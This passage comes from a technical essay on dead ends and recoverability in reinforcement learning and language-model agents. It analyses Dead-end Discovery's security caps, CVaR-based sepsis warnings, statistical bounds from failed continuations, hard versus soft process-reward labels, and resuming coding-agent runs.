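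The paper suggests that conventional learning might need tens of millions of episodes, but its conventional runs stopped at length 15, so any such figure for length 25 is an extrapolation. It also describes the conventional methods as slower at length 13 than at length 15, which is presumably a slip, because the bridge effect should make length 15 slower.

A further test, on a bridge of length 11, varied the share of steps governed by the secured policy from 20% to 100%. Learning was fastest at 100%, probably because at lower shares the agent spent the remaining steps taking whatever action looked best for the task, with no cap to keep it on the bridge.

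The bridge suits this method unusually well because steps off it have a true cap of 0 and steps along it have a true cap of 1. An agent that has learned the caps therefore wanders back and forth without falling. If it can only go forward from the first square and is equally likely to go either way from the others, it crosses a 24-step bridge in an average of $24^2 = 576$ steps. The uncapped agent's chance of crossing was at most one in 17 million. Few real tasks divide actions so cleanly into safe and fatal ones. Fatemi and colleagues also extended the method to neural networks and tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a less artificial setting.

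### Where no policy can comply

A policy's action probabilities in a state must add up to 1. A policy that respects all the caps in that state therefore exists if and only if the caps add up to at least 1.

No policy can meet the security condition in Damaged. The only action there is the repair, which the condition caps at probability 0.05, but an agent with one action must choose it with probability 1.

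The same is true of Lost, where every cap is 0. Read literally, the condition can't be met in any dead end, but this is harmless because no choice there affects the outcome. Applying the condition only to live states would exclude dead ends, but it wouldn't help with Damaged, which is live.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Fatemi and colleagues that a policy obeying the rule is secure, because the theorem doesn't establish that such a policy exists.

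The secure random walk still selects actions in these states. In Lost it chooses at random. In Damaged it divides the repair's cap of 0.05 by the sum of the caps, also 0.05, and so tries the repair with probability 1. Dividing by the sum keeps every probability within its cap only if the caps add up to at least 1. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say that the walk guarantees the security property, but the walk violates that property in Damaged. The violation is sensible, because the repair is the only chance of success.

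Their proof that the agent learns the right values for its task has a similar gap, since it assumes the agent explores using a secure policy. This probably matters little in practice, because Q-learning, the method they use, generally converges under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

Whether the caps can be met depends partly on the number of actions. No cap in a state exceeds $P^*(s)$, so with $n$ actions the caps can add up to 1 only if $P^*(s)$ is at least $1/n$. With the 25 treatments in the sepsis study, the rule is impossible to follow for any patient whose best chance of survival is below 4%. If the system in Damaged offered the same repair under twenty names, each would have a cap of 0.05 and the caps would add up to 1. An agent that chose among the names at random would then comply, but its chance of success would not change.

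An extra action can also make the condition possible to meet but harmful to obey. Suppose the agent in Damaged has a limited number of steps and can also list files, which changes nothing. Until the last step, listing files doesn't lead to a dead end, so the condition doesn't limit it. The agent can comply by listing files 95% of the time and trying the repair 5% of the time. After 20 steps, there is a 36% chance that it still hasn't tried the repair, which is the only action that could work. The stricter rule excludes this behaviour, but only because it caps both actions at 0.05 and so can't be met at all.

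A method that hands control to a recovery policy avoids the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, the recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of the proposed action is too high. This policy doesn't have to keep its choices within a set of caps, so it could try the repair in the Damaged state.

### Secure policies can do badly

Even where the caps can be met, meeting them doesn't make a policy good. Suppose an agent at Start chooses each restore half the time, and always tries the repair if it lands in Damaged. Its choices at Start are within both sets of caps, and its probability of success is

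$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.52 = 0.71.$$

An agent that always takes the careful restore succeeds with probability 0.9, but it violates the condition, which caps the probability of choosing that action at 0.9. To comply, it would have to take the quick restore with probability at least 0.1, which lowers its probability of success to at most 0.862. The agent gains nothing from this, because both restores are equally likely to lead straight to Lost, and mixing them sends some runs to Damaged that would otherwise have had a better chance of success.

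This drawback may be acceptable for an agent that is exploring. It has to try the quick restore to find out how bad it is, and the policy it uses after training has no caps. The 2021 version is harder to defend on these grounds because it applies to any given policy. Taken literally, it would forbid a doctor from always giving the best available treatment if that treatment had any risk of leading to a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues used their estimates to identify treatments to avoid, which doesn't require a doctor to choose at random among the rest.

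The protection against dead ends is also weaker than the word "security" suggests. If an action has a risk $\lambda$ of leading to a dead end and the agent chooses it with probability $1-\lambda$, the chance that the agent takes the action and reaches a dead end is $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which can be as high as one in four. In a task where each step offers a perfectly safe action and one that leads to a dead end half the time, a secure agent may choose the risky action on half its steps. It would then avoid a dead end for ten steps only 5.6% of the time. The condition is strict only about actions that are almost certain to be fatal, which is what the bridge game requires.

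### Graded caps on a binary foundation

The security condition limits how often a policy may choose each action, so it does not measure recoverability. A policy can satisfy it while giving up much of its chance of success, and even an optimal policy can violate it.

The security condition's caps can take any value from 0 to 1, but they depend on a yes-or-no classification of states as dead or alive. In the earlier example of a state from which an agent must complete six unlikely steps in a row, the agent's best chance of success is one in a million, so the state is alive. An action certain to lead there has $P_D = F_D = 0$, so the condition lets the agent choose it every time. If the last of the six steps were impossible, the state would be a dead end and the cap on the same action would be 0. A change of one in a million in the best chance of success therefore moves the cap from 1 to 0.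 Under the stricter rule, the cap would move only from one in a million to 0, because that rule bases the cap on the best chance of success after the action, without classifying states as dead or alive.

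## How should a state with a very small chance of success be classed?

The one-in-a-million state is a near-dead end, meaning its $P^*$ is above 0 but very small. Near-dead ends arise from randomness or missing information. If every action had only one possible outcome and the agent knew the full state, $P^*$ would be 0 or 1 in every state.

### A less and less reliable repair

Let $p$ be the chance that the single repair attempt in Damaged works. It has been 0.05 so far. The table shows what happens as it shrinks:

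| Repair chance $p$, equal to $P^*(\text{Damaged})$ | Best chance after the quick restore | Label of Damaged | Security condition's cap on the quick restore | Width of the range for a separating threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 | alive | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.5004 | alive | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5000004 | alive | 0.9 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0.5 | dead | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The graded measures in the first two columns approach their limits smoothly. The value lost by choosing the quick restore does too, rising from 0.38 to 0.40. The label changes only when $p$ is exactly 0. The cap on the quick restore also drops at that point, because Damaged then counts as a dead end.

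The last column gives the range allowed for the threshold in Dead-end Discovery's theorem. The threshold must lie above −1 and no higher than the value of the repair, which is $-(1-p)$, so the range has width $p$ and shrinks toward zero as $p$ does. At $p = 0$ the repair is certain to fail, so the upper limit is set instead by the riskiest remaining action, the quick restore. Its value is −0.5, and the range jumps to a width of 0.5. A threshold is therefore much harder to place when Damaged is nearly dead than when it is dead.

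Learned values make this worse. If each value may be wrong by up to $e$ in either direction, an action that is certain to fail can score as high as $-1+e$, and the repair can score as low as $-1+p-e$. A threshold is sure to separate them only if $p > 2e$. With errors of up to 0.01, a threshold may not separate certain failure from a repair that works one time in fifty or less.

### One try or many

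Damaged allows only one repair attempt. Suppose another state, Flaky, also offers a repair that works one time in twenty, but a failed attempt changes nothing and the agent can try again. Someone who watched a single attempt in each state would see no difference between them. With $n$ independent tries, however, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 1,000 tries | Unlimited tries |
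|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 92% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Flaky, the agent needs 20 tries on average. With enough steps left, it will almost certainly restore the data, so Flaky delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. If the chance of success were one in a million per try, the agent would need a million tries on average, and with 50 steps left it would in practice be no better off than in Damaged.

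The formula assumes that the outcome of each try is independent of the others, as when a connection drops at random. If the repair fails because the backup file is corrupt, later tries will fail for the same reason, as with the door that either always opens or never does.

With unlimited tries, even the graded measure jumps at $p = 0$, because $P^*(\text{Flaky})$ is 0 there and 1 for every positive $p$. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves that in a finite model, small changes in the transition probabilities cause only small changes in the best chance of success, as long as the set of possible transitions stays the same. If that set changes, an arbitrarily small change in a probability can move the best chance of success by 1. A fixed limit on the number of tries removes the jump, although with a high limit the chance still rises steeply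 just above $p = 0$.

Penalizing failure doesn't distinguish the two states well. Suppose each try carries a penalty of $c$ and failure carries a penalty of $D$. In Damaged, the single try is worth making when $c < pD$. In Flaky, trying until the repair works incurs an average total penalty of $c/p$, which is less than $D$ under the same condition. A planner that can give up for a penalty of $D$ therefore gives up in both states when $c > pD$, even though success is unlikely in Damaged and certain with repeated tries in Flaky.

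### Reasons to treat a near-dead end as dead

The usual reason for setting a cut-off above zero is cost. Suppose a team pays an average of $C$ for each task its agents solve, and finishing a given run costs a further $c$ and succeeds with probability $v$. Finishing such runs costs $c/v$ per success on average, so stopping them lowers the average cost per solved task if $v < c/C$. If a solved task costs 10 dollars and finishing the run costs 1, the cut-off is 0.1. If finishing costs 4 dollars, the cut-off is 0.4, and a run with a one-in-three chance of success is no longer worth finishing.

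*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) trained small language models to predict from a coding agent's last three steps whether its run would fail, then replayed completed runs to measure what early stopping would have saved. On 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, the main monitor would have lowered the cost per solved task by 24% for one agent. It would also have stopped about 40 of the 144 successful runs. The savings outweighed the lost solutions, so stopping those runs made financial sense, but it would have been wrong to record them as unrecoverable, since they went on to succeed.

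In another of their tests, the large model Claude Opus 5 was the best at ranking runs by their risk of failure, but using it as the monitor raised the cost per solved task by 35%, because its calls cost more than stopping runs saved.

An agent can also make the prediction itself. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy that stops a run as soon as the model estimates that finishing is impossible. Across models, this saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but it also lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so some of the runs that the models considered impossible could still have succeeded.

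Other methods fix the share of successful runs that a monitor may stop by mistake. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict failure from a model's internal activations and let the user choose what share of eventual successes must survive. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) also fixes this share and tries to catch as many failing runs as possible. Runs stopped under such a limit aren't necessarily near-dead ends. If 100 of 1,000 runs would succeed, a monitor that keeps 90% of the successes loses 10, perhaps among several hundred stopped runs. If 900 would succeed, it can lose 90, which could be most of the runs it stops.

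Model inaccuracy is a poor reason to relabel a state with a tiny chance of success from alive to dead. A chance of one in a million may be calculated from estimates with errors thousands of times larger, but the binary label depends only on which transitions are possible. As Chatterjee points out, people typically know which variables an action can change and estimate only the probabilities by observation.

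Careless handling of small probabilities can also create or remove dead ends. Someone who estimates a model from records might give every transition a tiny positive chance, in case the records missed it. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that every policy then reaches the target with probability 1. Even Lost would eventually lead to Restored. The opposite mistake is to delete all transitions with a probability below 0.1, which removes the repair from Flaky and turns a state with $P^* = 1$ into a dead end. A cut-off of 0.1 on $P^*$ itself would not do this, so a planner should calculate the chance of success first and round it afterwards.

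### Reasons to keep it alive

High stakes can make a small chance worth pursuing. If the lost database is worth 10 million dollars, a repair that works one time in twenty has an expected benefit of 500,000 dollars, while one that works one time in a million has an expected benefit of 10 dollars. If each repair costs 100 dollars, only the first is worth trying. Kolobov and colleagues assign an infinite penalty to failure for the climbers on Everest, which makes any positive chance of survival worth any finite price.

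$P^*$ already assumes the best possible agent, so a small $P^*$ can rise only if the available actions or the environment change. Another objection, that a better agent may come along later, therefore does not apply to it, though it is a good argument against calling a state dead because one agent nearly always fails there.

Small chances also add up over many runs. If 1,000 agents land in Damaged and all try the repair, about 50 will restore the data. An operator who treats all 1,000 as dead loses those 50 databases, even though that label is correct 95% of the time. If the repair had a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance of even one success among the 1,000 agents would be only about one in a thousand.

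Whether to stop depends on prices and stakes, which can change while the state stays the same. A log should therefore record the decision to stop separately from any claim that the state was a dead end. For a near-dead end, it should include the estimated chance of success within a stated number of tries.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

A sepsis patient may die if a warning comes too late, so a hospital might want one well before the patient's chance of survival is close to zero. Killian and colleagues designed Distributional Dead-end Discovery to give this earlier warning. The original method uses the expected outcome of each treatment, while theirs estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and averages only the worst part.

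This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. Suppose one action always wastes 10 hours, while another wastes 100 hours one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Both waste 10 hours on average, but in the worst tenth of cases the first wastes 10 hours and the second 100. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) explains that CVaR equals the ordinary average at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible outcome as $\alpha$ goes to 0.

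The method keeps the two-part design of Dead-end Discovery, with one network for bad endings and one for good endings:

1. For each treatment, each network produces 1,000 samples of the possible return.
2. The program sorts each set of samples and averages the lowest share $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the lowest 100.
3. It compares these averages with thresholds and flags treatments and states by the same rules as the original method.

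Killian and colleagues also add a training penalty that keeps the networks from overestimating treatments missing from the records. The worst-case average never exceeds the ordinary average, so if the values are exact, a policy satisfies the security condition when it keeps the probability of each action at or below 1 plus that action's worst-case average for bad endings.

### Earlier warnings and more of them

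In the Life-Gate navigation task, Killian and colleagues trained both methods on a million random steps. They then ran two deliberately poor policies 10,000 times, both of which led through the dead-end region. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new method raised its alarm an average of three steps earlier than the old one.

Their sepsis data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and covered 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. The results come from a test group of about 1,240 patients, including 167 who died. The paper also reports a 20% improvement in detection, which refers to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), not to the share of dying patients who were flagged. The AUC measures how well a method separates patients who died from survivors across all thresholds, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.663 to 0.791, a relative increase of 19%.

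Either change alone produced most of this gain. Adding only the training penalty to the old method raised the AUC to 0.769, and adding only the distributions raised it to 0.774. Adding the distributions to the penalty raised the AUC by a further 0.02. The main tests used a penalty weight of 0.035. At weights above 0.2, the new method did worse than the old one at every $\alpha$.

The flags at fixed thresholds show what the earlier warnings cost. The last column is calculated from the shares in the two before it:

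| Method | Patients who died, flagged at least once | Survivors flagged at least once | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end Discovery | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| Distributional, $\alpha = 1$ | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| Distributional, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| Distributional, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 91% | 70% | 17% |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the new method missed only 15 of the 167 patients who died, while the old one missed 99. But it also flagged about 745 survivors. A flag at this setting therefore raised a patient's estimated risk of death only from 13.5%, the death rate in the whole test group, to 17%. That could give a doctor a reason to look at the patient again, but it is weak evidence that the patient was beyond help. Killian and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave the choice of $\alpha$ to clinicians.

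The 10-hour lead is hard to interpret for the same reason. Killian and colleagues measured it with one fixed pair of thresholds for each method rather than at equal false-alarm rates, and a method that flags more patients will usually flag them sooner. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds.

### What the worst share adds when runs only succeed or fail

The example of the wasted hours had outcomes of different sizes. In the sepsis study, a patient either dies, for a return of −1, or survives, for a return of 0. Let $q$ be the probability of failure after an action. If $q$ is at least $\alpha$, the worst $\alpha$ of cases consists entirely of failures and has an average of −1. If $q$ is smaller, failures make up a fraction $q/\alpha$ of those cases. So

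$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{q}{\alpha}\right).$$

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes CVaR as the average after the probabilities have shifted in the most harmful way, with no outcome becoming more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. A failure probability of $q$ can therefore rise to $q/\alpha$, but not above 1, which leads to the same formula.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, every action with at least a 10% risk of failure has a value of −1, the same as an action that always fails. In the database example, that includes everything the agent can do before the data is restored:

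| State and action | Failure probability $q$ | Ordinary value, $-q$ | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, careful restore | 0.10 | −0.10 | −1 |
| Start, quick restore | 0.48 | −0.48 | −1 |
| Damaged, repair | 0.95 | −0.95 | −1 |
| Lost, anything | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The original theorem, that a value of −1 means certain failure, no longer holds. The measure does put near-dead ends in the same class as dead ends, but it also puts Start there, even though the best agent succeeds from Start nine times in ten. The caps on action probabilities also become impossible to meet, because both restores have a cap of 0.

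With exact values, $\alpha$ would do little more than move the threshold. An action's CVaR falls to −0.5 when $q$ reaches $0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold of −0.5 that Killian and colleagues used for bad endings therefore flags any action with at least a 5% risk of failure. The old method's threshold of −0.15 corresponds to a 15% risk, and changing it to −0.05 would give the same earlier warnings.

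Exact CVaR values also could not rank patients better than exact failure probabilities, because the formula never reverses the order of two actions and gives equal scores to all actions with a risk above $\alpha$. The equal scores matter most for patients in serious danger. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a treatment that cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20% leaves the score at −1. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a similar problem in training under the name "blindness to success". If the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes are all equally bad, a small improvement in the policy doesn't change the CVaR, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

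The results in the sepsis study don't follow the formula exactly, because the networks only approximate the true distributions. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, so a threshold of −0.5 should flag only patients whose risk of failure is at least 50%. The old method flags patients at 15%, so the new method should flag fewer, but it flagged more of both those who died and those who survived. The two sets of networks must have learned different risks for the same patients. The training penalty lowers the new estimates, and Fatemi and colleagues note that networks like those in the old method tend to overestimate values, which leads to missed warnings. The networks also differed in size and learning rate.

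The improvement in AUC is real, but it probably comes from better-trained estimates rather than from averaging the worst outcomes. Comparing the new networks' ordinary averages with their worst-case averages at equal false-alarm rates would test this directly. The worst-case average would be more useful if failures differed in severity, for example if an agent could lose one file or an entire database. Killian and colleagues tested only returns with two possible outcomes and list this as a limitation.

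## How many runs does it take to tell a dead state from an unlikely one?

So far, the chance of success from a state has come from a complete model or a network trained on records. Most language-model agents have neither, but researchers can still estimate the chance by saving a point in a run, letting the agent continue from it several times and counting the successes. If every continuation fails, the state may be a dead end, or it may just have a small chance of success. The more continuations are run without a success, the smaller that chance is likely to be.

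### One success against many failures

Failed runs can't prove that a state is dead, however many there are, though a single success proves that it is alive. If each run from a state succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ runs in a row all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is above 0 for every $p$ below 1. Proving that a state is dead takes an argument that covers every policy, such as the backward search or a proof that no permitted sequence of actions fixes the error.

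Failures do limit how large the chance can be. If all $n$ continuations failed, we can rule out every $p$ for which such a streak had a probability below 5%. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so the exact 95% upper bound is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
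| 8 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.12 |
| 59 | just under 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 299 | just under 0.01 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.001 |

If an agent fails in all eight continuations from a step, its chance of success from there could still be almost one in three, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.01, and so that the run has passed a point of no return at that level, takes at least 299 continuations from that step, all of them failures. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million.

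The bound applies only to the agent that made the attempts and the number of steps it had left. The hasty agent in the database example never tries the repair, so after 299 failures from Damaged we would correctly conclude that its chance of recovery is below 0.01, even though the best agent's chance from that state is 0.05.

The continuations must also be independent. A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so eight continuations from the same point may be identical.

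The probability that the true chance lies below the bound also depends on how common dead states are, so it need not be 95%. Suppose half of the saved states are dead and the other half have a 0.05 chance of success on each run. Eight failures raise the probability that a state is dead from 50% to only 60%. After 24 failures it is 77%, and after 100 it is above 99%. If the live states instead had a one-in-a-million chance, the probability would still be about 50% after 100 failures.

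Testing many states and keeping only those that always fail also makes the bound less reliable. If 1,000 states each have a 0.32 chance of success, about 46 will fail all eight runs, and the upper bound of 0.31 will be wrong for all of them.

### A threshold hidden in the number of tries

A common shortcut is to call a state recoverable if at least one of $K$ continuations succeeds. The label looks like the binary definition of a live state, and a positive label does prove that the state is alive. But a state with a chance of success $p$ gets that label with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which depends heavily on $K$:

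| Chance of success | Labelled recoverable at $K=8$ | at $K=24$ | at $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 71% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 21% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

The choice of $K$ therefore implicitly sets a value threshold. At $K=8$, a state with a 0.083 chance of success per run is labeled recoverable half the time. The chance needed for this falls to 0.028 at $K=24$ and 0.007 at $K=100$. Two studies with different values of $K$ can report different shares of recoverable states for the same agent on the same tasks.

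The threshold is also imprecise. If two people each run their own eight continuations from a state with a 0.05 chance of success, they will disagree on its label 45% of the time. Zero successes in eight and one success in eight lead to opposite labels, although they are similar evidence about the chance of success. Zero successes are compatible with any chance up to 0.31, and one success with any chance from 0.006 to 0.47.

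Increasing the number of runs, $K$, makes the test for a live state more accurate only if the program that checks the results makes no mistakes. If it wrongly accepts one failed run in 100, a dead state gets the label "recoverable" 8% of the time at $K=8$ and 63% at $K=100$.

The share of successes averages $p$ for any $K$, so it has no hidden threshold, and more continuations only reduce the noise. It also preserves information that the yes-or-no label loses. If one of eight continuations succeeded, a reader can work out the label from that count but can't recover the count from the label. The label can require fewer continuations, though, because one can stop at the first success. From a state with an even chance of success, that takes about two continuations on average instead of eight.

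### Does recoverability fall with depth?

*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (Guo, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the label with $K=8$ to improve training. In the main experiments, a language model attempts each maths problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Attempts that all start from the beginning tend to repeat the model's most likely routes, so Guo and colleagues also choose a point in a failed attempt and generate eight new endings from it. They favour late points, which fresh attempts rarely reach, but the new endings are most useful if some of them succeed.

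One study divided 636 failed attempts into 6,346 positions and sampled eight continuations from each. Average recoverability fell with relative depth, with a correlation of −0.79. The p-value of 0.0014 is about what a correlation of that size would give over 13 averaged points. In a model that predicts the recoverability label from depth alone, the odds of a positive label at the end of an attempt were about one thirteenth of those at the start. Depth was still only a moderate guide to single positions, with an AUC of 0.68.

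How steep the decline looks depends on $K$. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.3 early in an attempt to 0.03 near the end. At $K=8$, the share of positions labelled recoverable would fall from 94% to 22%. At $K=100$, the same drop would lower the share only from almost 100% to 95%. Bringing the upper bound for each failing position below 0.01 would also take many more continuations. Guo and colleagues generated about 51,000, and running 299 for every position would take 1.9 million.

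A position where all eight runs fail is generally not a dead end. A model can't delete what it has written, but it can declare a step wrong and start again. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model mixes up minutes and hours, re-evaluates and reaches the right answer. As long as there is room for a new solution, the best possible policy can succeed from any position in a solvable problem, so $P^*$ is 1. The labels therefore measure how often this particular model corrects itself in time. Some of the decline with depth may come from the length limit, since late positions leave less room for a correction.

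Rough labels are good enough for Guo and colleagues, who use depth only to bias the random choice of starting points and don't claim to know whether any single position is recoverable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their method reached 67.7% accuracy, while the standard method reached 66.2% even with 64 attempts per problem.

They also found that eight continuations from one point trained the model better than four from one point or four from each of two points. One of their explanations is that eight tries from a hard state are more likely to include a success. This fits the first comparison, since if each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 19% with four tries to 34% with eight. It fits the second less well, because four tries from each of two such points also give a 34% chance. Their other explanation fits both comparisons. Training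 scores each continuation against the average from its own point, and that average is steadier with eight results than with four.

### Starting again from before the error

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions. A much larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each segment of the reasoning was valid, and people checked its judgements. Zhu and colleagues then sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before an error, and counted a run as "locally recoverable" if any of them reached the right answer. More than 20% of the failed runs were locally recoverable.

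These continuations start before the error, so a success shows only that the model can avoid the mistake on another try. Resuming just after the invalid segment could test whether the model can recover once it has made the mistake.

The state we resume from can make a very large difference. In the database example, the hasty agent's mistake is choosing the quick restore. If we resume it from Start, before that choice, it succeeds half the time, so with eight continuations 99.6% of its failed runs would count as locally recoverable. If we resume it from Damaged, it never succeeds, so none of them would.

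Over 85% of the errors also started in the first 30% of a run, so returning to a point just before one of these early errors is close to starting the problem again. Comparing these retries with the same number of fresh attempts would show how much the saved beginning helps. If fresh attempts also solved 20% of the failed problems, the saved beginning would not help at all.

The 20% figure is hard to compare with other results because Zhu and colleagues describe the number of continuations only as "multiple". If every failed run had the same chance of success on each new try, 20% would correspond to a chance of 0.054 per try with four continuations and 0.002 with 100.

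The result supports the claim that many failures come from an unlucky turn rather than from missing knowledge. When a continuation succeeds, the model evidently could solve the problem from that point. The other runs, just under 80%, are harder to interpret. Nothing had gone wrong before the error, so the problems were still solvable. The failed continuations show only that this small model found them difficult.

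### Hard and soft labels

The same choice between a yes-or-no label and a share of successes arises in training process reward models. These are models that score each step of a solution, so that a developer can pick the best of several solutions or reward good steps during training. Paying people to label the steps is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, instead had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and compared the final answers with the known one. They tried two kinds of label:

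- A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.
- A soft label is the share of continuations that reach it.

Binary and soft labels are both 0 when every continuation fails. If a state has a 0.05 chance of success on each continuation, eight continuations all fail about two times in three, so the state often gets the same label as a dead end under either definition.

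Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgements of 160 steps. With four continuations, the hard labels matched those judgements for 86% of the steps. With more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human judgements.

The decline makes sense because the human judgements concerned whether a step was correct, not whether the right answer was still reachable. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model still reaches the right answer from it one time in twenty. The step gets a positive hard label 19% of the time with four continuations and 71% with 24. If the checker is reliable, more continuations make the hard label a better test of whether a state is alive, but they also cause more wrong steps to be labelled correct.

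Reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues chose hard labels for convenience, since a language model can learn them as a choice between two special tokens.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) ran a larger comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They collected about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each and ran eight continuations from every step. They then tested whether the resulting reward models could choose well among eight solutions to a problem, and whether they could find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The second test used an F1 score, which combined accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

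| Labels used in training | Accuracy when choosing among 8 solutions | F1 for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (any of 8) | 65.5% | 40.2 |
| Soft (share of 8) | 64.4% | 40.2 |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Hard labels were slightly better on the first test and no different on the second. None of the three models beat the 66.2% scored by a majority vote among the eight solutions. Although there were fewer human labels, they were far better for finding errors.

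In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the first error found from the continuations matched the one found by another language model. This cut three million samples to 1.5 million, and hard labels then clearly outperformed soft ones on both tests. They also tried requiring a larger share of continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. Results got worse as they raised the cut-off from 1/8 to 7/8, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success.

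One argument for hard labels is that a step is either correct or not, while a soft label forecasts what will happen later. A correct first step in a hard problem might leave the model with a 0.2 chance of success. With eight continuations from that step, the soft label, which is the share that succeed, would be around 0.2, as if the step were probably wrong. The hard label, which is positive if any of them succeeds, would be positive 83% of the time. The soft label is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over eight continuations from a state with an even chance of success.

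*MM-PRM* (2025), a study of maths problems with images, defends soft labels with much the same example, in which a sound step in a difficult problem may have a low share of successes, so a cut-off can misclassify it. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) also uses soft labels, because uncertain estimates near 0.5 then have less influence on training. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a high cut-off rejects many sound steps and the best cut-off Zhang and colleagues found was the lowest possible.

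*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of label. It uses soft labels for the steps just before the first point where every continuation fails, and hard labels elsewhere. A window of two steps worked well, while using only hard or only soft labels added noise. Within the window, a step's label is the share of continuations that succeed divided by the model's success rate from the start of the problem, with a maximum of 1. If a model solves a problem half the time from the start and 20% of the time after a step, the label is 0.4. This is the fraction of the original chance that remains, so the label measures value lost as well as the chance of success. Dividing by the starting rate also avoids marking down a sound step merely because the problem is hard.

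*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step separate labels for correctness and for the chance of reaching the right answer.

### When a false positive is a recovery

The gap between a correct step and a recoverable state appears to have widened since *Math-Shepherd*. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels for the steps of a large public dataset. Across seven models used to generate the continuations, the hard labels were right for only 61% to 67% of steps, compared with 86% in the earlier test. The two tests used different problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Xie and colleagues point out that a capable model may notice a wrong step and correct it, and this cause of labeling errors matters more as models improve.

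They treat such successes as noise. Another language model looks for continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly revising the step, and the program counts them as failures. This raised the accuracy of the labels to between 67% and 71%.

That correction would remove the runs that someone measuring recovery wants to count. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution treats 481 as a prime number, although it equals 13 × 37. If a continuation later tests 481, finds the factors and reaches the right answer, the model has recovered, even though the original step was wrong. A positive label is then a mistake if it means that the step was correct, but accurate if it means that the state was recoverable. The fact that hard labels work better for training reward models is therefore not evidence that they measure recoverability better.

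## What do measured success probabilities show about failed agent runs?

Researchers can estimate an agent's chance of success at many points in a run by running continuations from each one. These estimates form a curve that shows where the agent lost its chance of success. Shen and colleagues measured such curves for 107 failed runs by two coding agents. They also compared two rules for abandoning a run and starting again, one based on a graded value and the other on a fixed cut-off.

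### Resuming a run in the middle

The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. Each agent had at most 100 steps and succeeded if the project's tests passed after its changes.

A run can resume after step 30 only if the files are exactly as they were at that point. Shen and colleagues start a fresh copy of the system and use a program to repeat the recorded commands in order. After each command, the program compares the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps and temporary file names. If anything else differs, they drop the run. Otherwise, the agent receives the transcript up to step 30, with nothing added, and continues with 70 steps left and a new random seed.

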